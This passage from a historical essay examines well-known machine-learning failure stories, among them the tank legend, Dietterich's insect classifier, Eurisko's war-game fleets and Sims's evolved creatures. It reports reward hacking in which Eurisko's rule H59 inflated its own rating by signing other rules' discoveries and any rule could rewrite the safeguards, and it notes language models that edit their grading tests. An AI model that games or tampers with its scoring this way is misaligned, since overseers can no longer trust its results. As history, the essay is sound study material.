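There were other candidates. In *Automatic Photo Reading* (1963), Hawkins and Munsey, working at a Ford laboratory in Newport Beach, near Los Angeles, described a way to detect simple objects in aerial photographs. Two more documents are in the CIA's archive. *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* includes a summary of a design for a "photo interpretation automaton" that would recognize objects in aerial photographs. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery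 Screening* (1966) is closer to Fredkin's description. Its unnamed contractor simulated a learning machine called CONFLEX I, which adjusted its weights after each mistake until it classified all the training pictures correctly. The classes included tanks, aircraft, bridges and various backgrounds.

This report weakens one of Branwen's arguments. He argues that if the Army had sponsored other neural network projects on tanks, declassified reports about them should have turned up by now. The CIA released this one in 2005. It shows that the Philco team was not the only one to train a program on tanks, though it does not record the failure described in the legend.

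Branwen also treats the lack of confirmation as evidence against the story. Fredkin knew many people in a small field and would probably have heard if somebody had proved him right, and Kanal remembered only success. Kanal's memory is weak evidence, because he was describing his own work and the final reports were secret. Kaufman similarly pointed out that no participant has come forward to correct the story, even though it is famous. He had also thought it suspicious that people were calling the story a legend only five or ten years after it could have happened. He withdrew that point in 2017, when a reader showed him the 1964 paper and he realized how early the work had begun.

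Branwen has good grounds for saying that nobody has documented the story as people usually tell it. There is no witness to the ending in which the Pentagon exposes the network. His account of the story's origin is plausible but unproven. His stronger claim, that the project at the root of the story could not have had this fault, depends on whether he has identified the right project.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI system failures, nevertheless lists the story as an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The reports attached to the entry include Branwen's essay arguing that the story was an urban legend.

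### Minsky's chorales and Dietterich's bubbles

Minsky told the tank story in a recorded interview in 2011, right after one he knew at first hand. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron on pages of music to separate chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that in one bottom corner of the pages, one group had single whole notes where the other usually had four quarter notes, so a perceptron could separate the groups by the ink at that spot alone. He told his friend, who checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron was doing this.

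This story is Minsky's first-hand recollection, though he was not sure whether it was the left or the right corner and gave neither a date nor the friend's name. He did say who noticed the cue and how they checked it. His tank story has the same moral, but he attributed it only to "one of our research institutions" and mentioned no witness, and it remains untraced.

More recent cases are better documented. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, describing one from his own laboratory. His group wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, kept in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that the answer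 depends on, showed that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

This is the same mistake as in the legend, including the photographs taken on different days, and the person responsible reported it. Holding back some photographs for a test would not have helped, because they would have had the same bubbles. Dietterich's remedy was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and been useless for telling them apart.

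New pictures exposed a similar fault in a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats. Gidi Shperber's first classifier solved the problem almost immediately, then failed on the competition's validation images because it was possible to predict the fish from the boat. The pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals had a similar fault, as did a network that Dan Piponi reported from his own workplace. The hospitals that sent its X-rays specialized in different injuries, and the network used annotations on the X-rays to identify the hospital.

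Tests across whole collections of images suggest that such cues usually reduce a program's accuracy on new pictures without ruining it. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to guess which of several well-known collections a photograph came from. It did better than chance, so each collection had a recognizable style. They also found that a program trained to recognize cars in one collection scored 57 percent there but 36 percent on cars from another, so some of what it had learned was peculiar to the first collection. According to Branwen, no pairing of collections brought the score close to zero. Unlike the network in the legend, which learns nothing about tanks, these programs had learned something about cars as well as the habits of whoever collected the pictures.

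It can be hard to decide whether a cue is wrong. Dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a skin lesion only when it worries them, and in press coverage from around 2017 the developers of one skin cancer classifier said that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. A ruler is evidence that a doctor was suspicious, though it has nothing to do with the biology of cancer. The cue will keep working as long as doctors measure only the lesions that worry them, but it will fail if a patient takes the photograph at home or a clinic measures every lesion. Another group showed that the purple ink some doctors use to mark suspicious lesions raised a commercial program's estimate of malignancy. Branwen points out that this does not prove the program would do worse in a real clinic, which would take a field trial to establish.

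In other cases, the source of the pictures is the problem. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed in 2016 that a network could tell from a face whether someone was a criminal. After heavy criticism, they explained that the criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, while most of the others came from the websites of organizations such as law firms and estate agencies. The network could have learned to tell the two kinds of portrait apart, but nobody has shown that it did. Anyone who says so without a test is guessing, as Fredkin was.

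### Whether the fault is still common

Branwen accepts that networks can learn the wrong cues but thinks the tank story exaggerates the problem. He argues that modern practice makes the failure in the legend unlikely. Engineers often standardize the brightness of their pictures before training and add copies that are lighter, darker, cropped or flipped, so that overall brightness no longer predicts the label. Most image networks also start with weights that already respond to edges and shapes, because they were trained on a million or more varied photographs. If a network still relied on the sky, a saliency map should show it.

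These measures work against the cues people have thought of. Changing the brightness of Dietterich's photographs would not have removed the bubbles. The saliency map revealed the fault, as Branwen would predict, but only because somebody made one and looked at it even though the results already seemed good.

Branwen also argues that if the problem were serious and common, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a fiction from fifty years ago. His own list contains about a dozen cases, some of them doubtful, and he notes that ordinary tests on held-out data caught most of them. This is a fair argument against the view that neural networks generally fail in this way. It is weaker as an estimate of how often they do, because researchers hear mainly about mistakes that someone detected and was willing to admit, and Dietterich wrote that he was embarrassed by his.

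### The wolf in the snow

One modern example is itself becoming a legend. In June 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote that a neural network had learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking at the background, because the wolves in its pictures stood on snow and the dogs on grass. He presented this as a mistake by the network's makers.

His source was *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues. They had invented LIME, a method that shows users which parts of an input led to a program's answer. To test whether it would help people recognize an untrustworthy classifier, they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They reported that almost everyone in the experiment worked out the role of the snow after seeing LIME's explanations.

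Within about a year, a retelling had changed the story by dropping one word, "intentionally". Retellings of the version in Dreyfus's book dropped "the legend of" in much the same way. The change matters because the experiment is evidence that people can detect a wrong cue with the right tool, whereas the anecdote seems to be evidence that wrong cues arise by accident, which the paper does not support. Anyone can correct the error in a few minutes, since the paper is easy to find and describes how the experiment was done.

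### Teaching with a story that may be untrue

Many people who tell the tank story know that it is doubtful. Fraser wrote that it might be apocryphal "but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem perfectly. David Gerhard, in a 2003 technical report, called it probably apocryphal but said that it described a real difficulty. Whitby introduced it to beginners as a famous urban myth. On this view, the story is useful as a fable even if it never happened, because a student who remembers it will ask where the training pictures came from.

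Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on how people discuss AI, and that students cannot learn from a myth how common or serious the fault is. Nor does the story help people who build diagnostic tools, because they need real failures to test them on. He also fears that it makes people complacent. Its network is a toy that fails completely and rather comically, and a person can find the reason by comparing two piles of photographs. Modern networks work well enough to be used, and some of their failures are much harder to explain. For instance, a small, deliberate change to an image can cause an otherwise accurate network to give a wildly wrong answer.

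Finally, he objects that the story distracts from badly chosen objectives, which he considers the greater danger because better data cannot correct them.

The teachers' reply works for the simple warning that a program may learn any difference between two sets of examples. That warning follows from how training works, so an invented case can illustrate it as well as a real one. But people have drawn many other lessons from the story. Goodacre and colleagues took it to show that chemists should choose representative samples. Fraser concluded that a network with more than a few dozen neurons is practically impossible to understand. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a network must resemble the human brain, even in its upbringing, if it is to generalize as people do. An event that may not have happened is no evidence for the last two conclusions, which are broad claims about machines, and Dietterich's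 saliency map is direct evidence against Fraser's.

It is also unclear whether knowing the story protects people from the mistake. Dietterich called his own error "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)", so he evidently knew the legend, yet his laboratory still photographed the insects one box at a time. His account would serve a teacher at least as well as the tank story, because it is short and slightly ridiculous, has a named witness, and ends with advice students can follow, which is to photograph the specimens in random order.

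## Eurisko, 1981 to 1983: loopholes in a war game and a rule that credited itself

Unlike the tank story, the best-known stories about Eurisko come from the program's creator, Douglas Lenat. His paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program, which he built at Stanford University to make discoveries. The program helped him win a national war-game championship twice by exploiting gaps in the rules. In separate work, one of Eurisko's own rules earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

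The two stories differ in whether Lenat wanted the result, though people often tell them together as examples of a machine that cheats. He entered the war game to win it, so he wanted a fleet that exploited the rules. The rule that falsified the records behind the program's ratings was scorer tampering, which he did not want.

### How Eurisko worked

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described an earlier program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

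After about 200 discoveries, AM's new concepts began to get worse. The share of good ones fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, and AM defined, for example, numbers that were both odd and even. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic AM had reached, so in 1976 he began work on Eurisko, a program meant to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

Eurisko keeps its knowledge in "units", which are named records with labeled slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in the war game, includes a slot listing the categories the gun belongs to and another pointing to a table of its chances of hitting. Each heuristic, or rule, is also a unit, with slots for the conditions for using it and the actions to take. Eurisko can therefore apply rules to other rules just as it applies them to weapons.

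Units have ratings from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's Worth slot rated how useful energy guns were on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that armor could make a ship invulnerable to them. A separate slot, MyWorth, rated how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learned little.

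The program works through agendas of tasks, each with a priority. It takes the most promising task, collects the rules that might help, runs them, and records what happened. Other things being equal, it prefers rules with a higher Worth, so these ratings influence what it does next.

Eurisko could also change its own code. Lenat had written units for about 200 functions of Interlisp, the language he used, and for about half of the program's own functions. Eurisko tried replacing EQUAL, which checks whether two pieces of data have the same contents, with EQ, a quicker check that they are the same object in memory. This occasionally helped, but Lenat called most of the replacements "downright bugs", since two separate lists can have the same contents. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its overall operation, but he reported that its attempts always produced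 bugs.

### The Traveller tournaments

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets fought in pairs through six elimination rounds. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A player made about 50 choices for each ship, and if each choice had ten options, a ship had 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

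Lenat added 146 units to Eurisko by hand, covering weapons, armor, types of damage and the conduct of a battle. He also gave it a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet using a linear program, the kind of calculation behind Stigler's diet, and most contestants brought something like it.

Eurisko changed the fleet at random, discarded illegal designs, and had the rest fight simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle, it looked for differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules, any of which would have favored the winner. It checked these against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and had them fight. Soon it had rules favoring more ships, smaller ships and thicker armor, and it used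 them to guide later changes.

By the time he wrote the paper, Lenat had used 1,300 hours of processor time on this work. Johnson put the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. That would average just under eight minutes per battle, which roughly agrees with Lenat's figures. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of running, removing rules he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the victory "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone.

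The fleet that Lenat took to San Mateo, California, in July 1981 had 96 ships, and the rules allowed 100. Seventy-five were slow, heavily armored ships of a single type, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 large ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost 5. After the second exchange, the enemy had 11 ships and Eurisko had 70. After two more, the enemy had 1 and Eurisko had 46, and another round finished the battle. Eurisko lost more ships than it sank in every exchange except perhaps the last, but it had enough ships to absorb the losses.

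Some of its advantages came from oddities in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough. Most of the ships also carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon but could absorb a hit under the game's rules for assigning damage.

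Eurisko found another advantage by accident when, in one simulated battle, a lifeboat from a losing fleet survived round after round because it was too small and agile to hit. Eurisko made such a boat a standard part of its fleet, then designed an unarmored ship whose only use was to destroy enemy boats of the same kind. In the final round in San Mateo, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, it could leave only the boat in the front line, repair all its other ships and effectively begin the battle again, as often as Lenat liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

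That opponent had also brought heavily armored ships with few large weapons, and Lenat wrote that the runner-up's fleet was similar to Eurisko's but less extreme. So at least one other contestant had come close to the same basic strategy.

For 1982 the organizers changed several rules, including a ban on repairing damaged ships that made the unhittable boat almost useless. Eurisko kept its more general lessons, including that the best choice was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. It won again with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armor. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. He also said that they had asked him not to return and had threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. But he wrote in his own paper, revised in October 1982, that he looked forward to competing in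 1983. The request may have come after that, but Lenat is the only source for it.

Whether Eurisko's fleet was a case of specification gaming depends on whose purpose matters. Lenat wrote that his goal was "to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare". The simulated battles followed the tournament's rules, so he got what he wanted. The organizers wanted a contest that looked something like a war in space, and the rules were a proxy for that. For them, a ship with two spare crew members to defeat a rounding rule was specification gaming. If someone had used the program to design real warships, the fleet would have been an environment exploit, because the ships relied on peculiarities of the simulated world.

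Lenat thought that Eurisko benefited from its lack of common sense. It had few preconceptions about what makes a good fleet, whereas human players started from what works in real life. The same lack of common sense had led Dantzig's computer to prescribe 200 bouillon cubes a day, but a tournament fleet only had to win under the rules as written.

### Malcolm Gladwell's version

Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* article "How David Beats Goliath" used the tournaments as an example of how underdogs win. Gladwell wrote that Lenat did not advise the program or steer it towards any strategy, but in the 1983 paper Lenat says he supplied the first fleet and regularly edited the results, and he claims more than half the credit. Gladwell also wrote that Eurisko ran for ten hours a night for about a month on a hundred computers. That would be about 30,000 hours of computer time, whereas the paper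 gives 1,300 and mentions overnight runs on "one or more" machines.

Gladwell quoted Lenat as saying that the small ships of 1981 had no defense. The paper describes most of those ships as heavily armored, while the 1982 fleet had no armor. Lenat was speaking nearly three decades later and may have confused the two fleets. He also told Gladwell that in 1982 Eurisko sank its own damaged ships to keep the fleet's agility high. The paper covers the second tournament only briefly and doesn't mention this, so the trick may be real, but the evidence for it is Lenat's recollection.

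### The rule that signed other rules' discoveries

Lenat told the story of rule H59 in one paragraph. H59 was among the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and its Worth soon reached 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat and others he did not name examined it excitedly but could not see what was so good about it. They monitored it carefully and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

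Lenat did not publish the formula Eurisko used to adjust a rule's Worth, so this example uses an invented one. Rules A and B make conjectures, and rule H only adds its name to the list of discoverers of good ones. All three start with a Worth of 500. When a conjecture turns out well, each rule listed as a discoverer gains one-fifth of the difference between its current Worth and 1,000. When a conjecture turns out badly, each listed rule loses one-fifth of its Worth.

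| Round | Conjecture | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | A makes a good one | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | B makes a bad one | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | B makes a good one | 600 | 520 | 680 |
| 4 | A makes a bad one | 480 | 520 | 680 |
| 5 | A makes a good one | 584 | 520 | 744 |
| 6 | B makes a good one | 584 | 616 | 795 |

H finishes well ahead of the rules that did the work. It shares in every success and never in a failure, because it adds its name only after the program has rated the conjecture. If it had signed all six conjectures, it would have finished at 659. After n good conjectures its Worth is

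1,000 − 500 × 0.8ⁿ,

which passes 999 when n is 28. A and B can't reach that level while some of their conjectures keep failing.

A log of a Eurisko run on 29 March 1981 shows how a false rating could affect the program's work. The log is preserved in SAILDART (1981), an archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory. During the run, Eurisko made several altered copies of H19, a rule that deletes duplicates. For an ordinary copy with a Worth of 150, the task of finding uses for it had a priority of 426. A random change raised one copy's Worth to 814 without altering the rest of the rule, and the priority of the same task rose to 758. Each priority is the average of the copy's Worth and 702. Eurisko deleted the new copy because it did nothing that H19 didn't already do, but the task of studying it stayed on the agenda, and Eurisko still worked on that task.

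The log also shows a random change that redirected credit. A rule called H5 lists itself as a contributor to each task it proposes. In one altered copy of H5, Eurisko replaced the name "H5" in that instruction with "H5-1", the name of a different copy. The altered rule would have credited H5-1 for tasks that H5-1 had not proposed. H59 may have arisen through similar changes, but Lenat did not explain its origin.

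H59 probably didn't need a goal of its own. Eurisko varied its rules and favored those with high ratings, so a rule that happened to alter the records could score well, as did the software repair that deleted the answer files.

Lenat reported that this sort of trick was particularly hard to prevent because the rules could change any safeguard he wrote. Suppose he had added a function that removed a rule's name from a discovery unless that rule had run before the conjecture appeared. Another rule could change the function to approve every name. H59 would then earn undeserved credit again, and the rule that made the change might too. A second function guarding the first would be just as easy to change.

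Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Samuel had done something similar when he forced his checkers program to keep the piece advantage in its score. A protected check doesn't need a second check to guard it against the program's own rules. But if the protected code calculates credit from a list of discoverers that any rule can edit, H59 can still add its name to the list, so the records need protection too. Lenat did not say what his protected code contained, or whether it stopped every such trick. The same problem has since appeared in language models that edit the tests used to grade them.

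### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

Lenat called his other example "even stranger". In what he described as a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was machine-made too, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

This rule called for deleting a whole class of rules, including itself, rather than gaming a score. Eurisko regularly deleted single rules that had turned out badly. In one case it made a looser version of a rule called H12 by changing "and" to "or" in the conditions for using it. The new version met its conditions much more often but was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it and created a rule against making that kind of change. This was a sensible response to the evidence about one rule. The general ban would have removed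 good rules along with bad ones, and the good rules survived only because the ban happened to delete itself first.

Both stories changed as soon as other people retold them. Richard Forsyth used the one about deletion in a 1984 book on expert systems, and *EURISKO*, on Kenyon's website, quotes the passage. Forsyth wrote that Eurisko had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, and that the first rule it erased was the one against machine-made rules. Lenat had written that this rule was "one of the first" erased, and his paper doesn't mention a comparison with human rules. Forsyth also used the story to illustrate the program's "rudimentary self-consciousness". Eurisko did keep records of its own performance, but the rule led to its own deletion only because nobody had made an exception for it.

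In Johnson's account of H59, also from 1984, the rule searched for new concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their "My Creator" slots. He ended his article by saying that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Lenat had written instead about conjectures, and about a rule that listed itself as one of several discoverers. Johnson, who had interviewed Lenat, may have heard the different details from him or may have simplified the paper.

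A Eurisko article on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often discuss AI risk, says that the rule credited itself with creating other useful heuristics and that Eurisko therefore used it more often. The 1983 paper doesn't mention this increase, but it is likely, because the program favored rules with a high Worth. The article places the episode among Lenat's overnight runs for the Traveller tournament. Lenat described it in a separate part of his paper, about the program's work on heuristics themselves, and gave no date. Placing it in the tournament runs makes it easier to treat the tournament and H59 as two examples of the same fault.

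### One author and no trace

Lenat built the program and wrote the paper at the time, so H59 is much better documented than the tank story. The paper describes what the rule did and how he responded, but it does not include the rule's code, a record of the run or the conjectures to which H59 had added its name. Lenat is also the only witness known to have written about the incident.

There is evidence for the tournament victories besides Lenat's word. He cited a report by Wiseman, in a magazine for Traveller players, for the details of the 1981 result and a full listing of the fleet. That report would not show how much of the design came from Eurisko, so readers have to rely on Lenat for that and for everything about H59.

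Lenat's account of AM had already drawn criticism in 1984, when G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna published "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology" in the same journal as the Eurisko paper. They argued that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive results, and that Lenat's general description of the program did not match the details he gave. Other researchers could not easily tell how much AM had discovered and how much Lenat had built into it.

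In the same issue, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave their own explanation, which emphasized how the programs represented concepts. Lenat had set out much of it the year before. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of Lisp, the language family that includes Interlisp. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that everything in it was too. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it had the definition of a list of lists, which is also a reasonable idea. Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to the code often produced meaningful concepts. Lenat admitted that, in this light, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

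AM's decline and Lenat's early trouble with Eurisko had the same cause. The longer a piece of code was, the less likely a random change to it was to give anything sensible. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the conditions and actions of heuristics often ran to more than a page. Lenat broke the heuristics into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and changes to them began to work much more often.

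The criticism is a reason to be careful with Lenat's broad claims about what his programs discovered. It has less force against the story of H59, which is a narrow claim about one bug. In the log of March 1981, Eurisko alters ratings and credit instructions in copies of its rules, which supports some of the story's background. H59 doesn't appear in the log, which ends when the program stops with an error during its 294th task.

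### The recovered code

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame noticed that Lenat's thesis listed the names of AM's files, and searched for them. The search led to the SAILDART archive, where Lenat's files had been password-protected until his death. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files include AM, Eurisko and material related to Traveller.

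Another programmer soon had Eurisko running in Medley, a modern revival of the Interlisp system, with "almost no changes", according to White_Flame. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for compiling and starting the program, so anyone can now run it.

Neither of them mentions H59 or reports a run in which a rule raised its own rating. It is still unclear whether the rule survives somewhere in the files, and a search for its name may not settle this, because its code may be under a different name. In the 1981 log, Eurisko named each altered copy after the original rule, as in H19-3. Lenat's paper uses plain numbers for some rules that people wrote, such as H61, so he may have given H59 its number afterwards.

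The rule could also be gone for good, because Eurisko created it during a run and it would survive only if somebody saved the program's units afterwards. Rerunning the recovered program would not necessarily recreate it, since many of Eurisko's changes are random and Lenat influenced the results by removing some rules and rewarding others. H59 might work in a version from before Lenat added the protected code but be blocked in a later one.

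A recent project on a still older program, the Logic Theorist, shows how much a reconstruction can establish. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the program in the mid-1950s to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, wrote an interpreter for its extinct programming language and ran a version of the program from a listing printed in 1963. More than 99 percent of the code was original, and the program proved 16 of the 23 theorems he tried.

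The usual claim is that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Chapter 2 of the book. Shrager's result is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. He tried only 16 theorems from that chapter, of which the program proved 13. The other seven he tried came from later chapters. He also ran a 1963 rewrite of the program with a limit on its effort, whereas the original result dates from 1957.

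Shrager writes in his historical section that Newell and Simon's program was not yet running on a machine at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which helped to found AI as a field, and that its authors had been simulating parts of it by hand. His introduction, however, repeats the common claim that Newell and Simon brought a working program to the workshop. Old documents helped to check this claim, which running the 1963 code could not have done.

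A similar project could test Lenat's account of AM against the program, which would help settle the dispute with Ritchie and Hanna. The recovered files may not match the thesis exactly. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame notes that one file is much newer than the rest and that somebody split another in two.

A researcher could test the H59 story by writing the rule from Lenat's description and adding it to a copy of Eurisko that lacks the protected code. If the rule's Worth climbed towards 999 while it discovered nothing, that would show the trick works as he described. But to prove that Eurisko once produced such a rule by itself, someone would need to find the saved rule or a log of the run.

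## Simulated creatures and badly shaped rewards, 1994 to 1999

Eurisko's rule H59 got its rating by altering the program's records. In the best-known cases of the 1990s, the records were accurate, but the scoring rewarded movements the designers had not thought to rule out.

Several of these cases concern virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved at Thinking Machines, which built a parallel computer called the Connection Machine. He published two papers on them in 1994. Sims let each creature's body and controller evolve together, whereas other researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures with bodies designed by hand.

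### How Sims evolved his creatures

Each creature consisted of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genetic description was a graph made of connected nodes. Each node specified the size of a block, the type of joint that attached it and a small control circuit, and each connection specified where to attach the next block. A node could connect to itself, which produced a chain of similar blocks, or twice to another node, which produced a pair of limbs. Every copy of a block included a copy of its circuit, so one mutation could add a flipper with the circuit needed to move it.

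The circuits took readings from sensors for joint angle, contact and light. They passed these through units that could add, multiply, compare or generate regular waves, and the results acted as forces on the joints.

A typical run started with 300 random creatures. The computer simulated each one for perhaps 10 seconds and gave it a score. The highest-scoring fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. About 40 percent of the offspring had one parent, and the rest combined two. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors.

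For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, added water resistance and scored the speed of the creature's center of mass. He measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so straight swimming scored better than circling. He also gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so steady swimming scored better than a single initial push. For land, he turned gravity back on, added a floor with friction and scored only horizontal speed.

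Some swimmers evolved to paddle with flippers, and others to wind through the water like snakes. Some land creatures just rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Sims used "walking" loosely to mean any movement over land, so these creatures did what he wanted.

### Falling over and free energy

Sims did not want creatures that got their speed from falling over. If a rigid 10-meter pole topples while friction holds its foot in place, its center of mass moves from 5 meters above the foot to 5 meters to one side. Over a 10-second test, that averages 0.5 meters per second of horizontal speed. A small creature that shuffles along at 0.3 meters per second would score lower. A pole twice as tall would score about twice as much, so selection would favor tall creatures over ones that walk.

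This fault is an omission, like the dust robot's. Sims changed the starting position rather than the score. Before each test on land, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's center of mass had sunk as low as it would go, so the pole would begin the test lying down.

In his second paper, pairs of creatures competed for a cube. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from it, the first creature's score is

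1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂).

A creature that ends 1 meter from the cube, with its opponent 3 meters away, scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. A tall creature could win by toppling onto the cube, a strategy Sims called "inelegant". He therefore let the creatures settle first and started each one behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures began farther back. He reported that some still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward.

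Errors in the simulated physics were a different problem. A simulator advances in small steps, and each step can introduce a slight error. Consider a crude simulation of a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity v in suitable units. At each step of length h it calculates

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hx.

The energy of a real spring without friction is proportional to x² + v² and stays constant. In the simulation, squaring the new values and adding them gives

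(1 + h²)(x² + v²),

so the energy grows at every step. If h is 0.1, it grows by 1 percent a step and is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. A limb that swung like this would supply free energy, and an algorithm that selected for speed would favor it. This would be an environment exploit.

Sims used a much more accurate method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the length of its steps. He shortened the steps further when blocks sank too far into each other, and gave a score of zero to creatures whose blocks still overlapped after an attempt to separate them. He warned that any energy leaks, or even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that letting creatures find these errors could be a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one.

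These are contemporary reports, and Sims gave enough detail for others to copy his precautions. But the papers do not describe a particular creature that grew tall in order to topple, or a particular bug that a creature exploited. Sims evidently saw some creatures cheat, since his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* points to a video of "bloopers" that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

Later retellings add more detail. N. Katherine Hayles wrote in 1999 that some creatures had developed paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because of a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. She also wrote that exceptionally tall creatures had won the cube by falling on it, and that Sims had limited how tall creatures could get. The 1994 papers don't mention the paddles. They describe the sloping plane and a limit on the number of blocks, but no limit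 on height. Hayles may have learned about the paddles from the video or from Sims. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen writes that the creatures "paddle themselves at high velocity", which leaves out that they were hitting their own bodies.

### Danny Hillis's rounding error

Branwen also quotes Danny Hillis as evidence that evolution exploited rounding. Hillis said that early walking machines evolved on the Connection Machine "took advantage of an obscure round-off error in the floating-point unit", and that the programmers had not known the error existed. The floating-point unit is the part of a processor that calculates with fractions and very large or small numbers. It keeps only a fixed number of digits, so it has to round many results.

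A simplified example shows how a creature could gain distance from rounding errors. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and a creature is at 1,000 millimeters. A push of 0.6 millimeters forward takes it to 1,000.6, which the computer rounds to 1,001. A push of 0.3 millimeters back takes it to 1,000.7, which rounds to 1,001 again, as does a second such push. The three pushes should cancel out, but the creature has moved forward a millimeter and can repeat the sequence. Real processors keep far more digits, so the creature would gain much less each time.

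Hillis was well placed to know about such an error. Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays and conversations, lists him as cofounder and chief scientist of Thinking Machines. But Branwen does not say where or when Hillis made the remark, so it is a second-hand report. The original, if found, may show whether Hillis saw the error himself or heard about it from a colleague.

It is also unclear what the remark refers to. Branwen takes it to be about Sims's creatures and adds in brackets that the machine was a CM-5, the model Sims used. The quotation mentions neither Sims nor the model, and it doesn't explain why the programmers were surprised. They would have known that every floating-point unit rounds its results, so Hillis may have meant a flaw in the unit's design. That would make this an exploit of the hardware, as in the circuits that other researchers evolved later in the decade.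 Somebody would have had to trace a creature's movement to the error, and the quotation has no details of who did this or how. Sims's warning about rounding makes the story plausible, but he was predicting what evolving creatures would do rather than reporting a case.

### Taylor and Massey try it again

Few people tried to repeat Sims's work in the years after he published it. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001), Taylor and Massey described a version they built in 1999 and early 2000 at MathEngine, a company that sold physics software. They copied most of Sims's design but used the company's simulator, ordinary PCs, rounded cylinders instead of blocks, and joints that turned towards a desired angle. Their runs took four to eight hours and, like Sims's, had 300 creatures and 50 to 100 generations.

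The method worked, and they got many snake-like swimmers and some creatures that crawled. But they found it surprisingly hard to write a score that rewarded moving forward. When they scored creatures by how far the center of mass had moved, they often got swimmers that pushed off once and then drifted to a halt.

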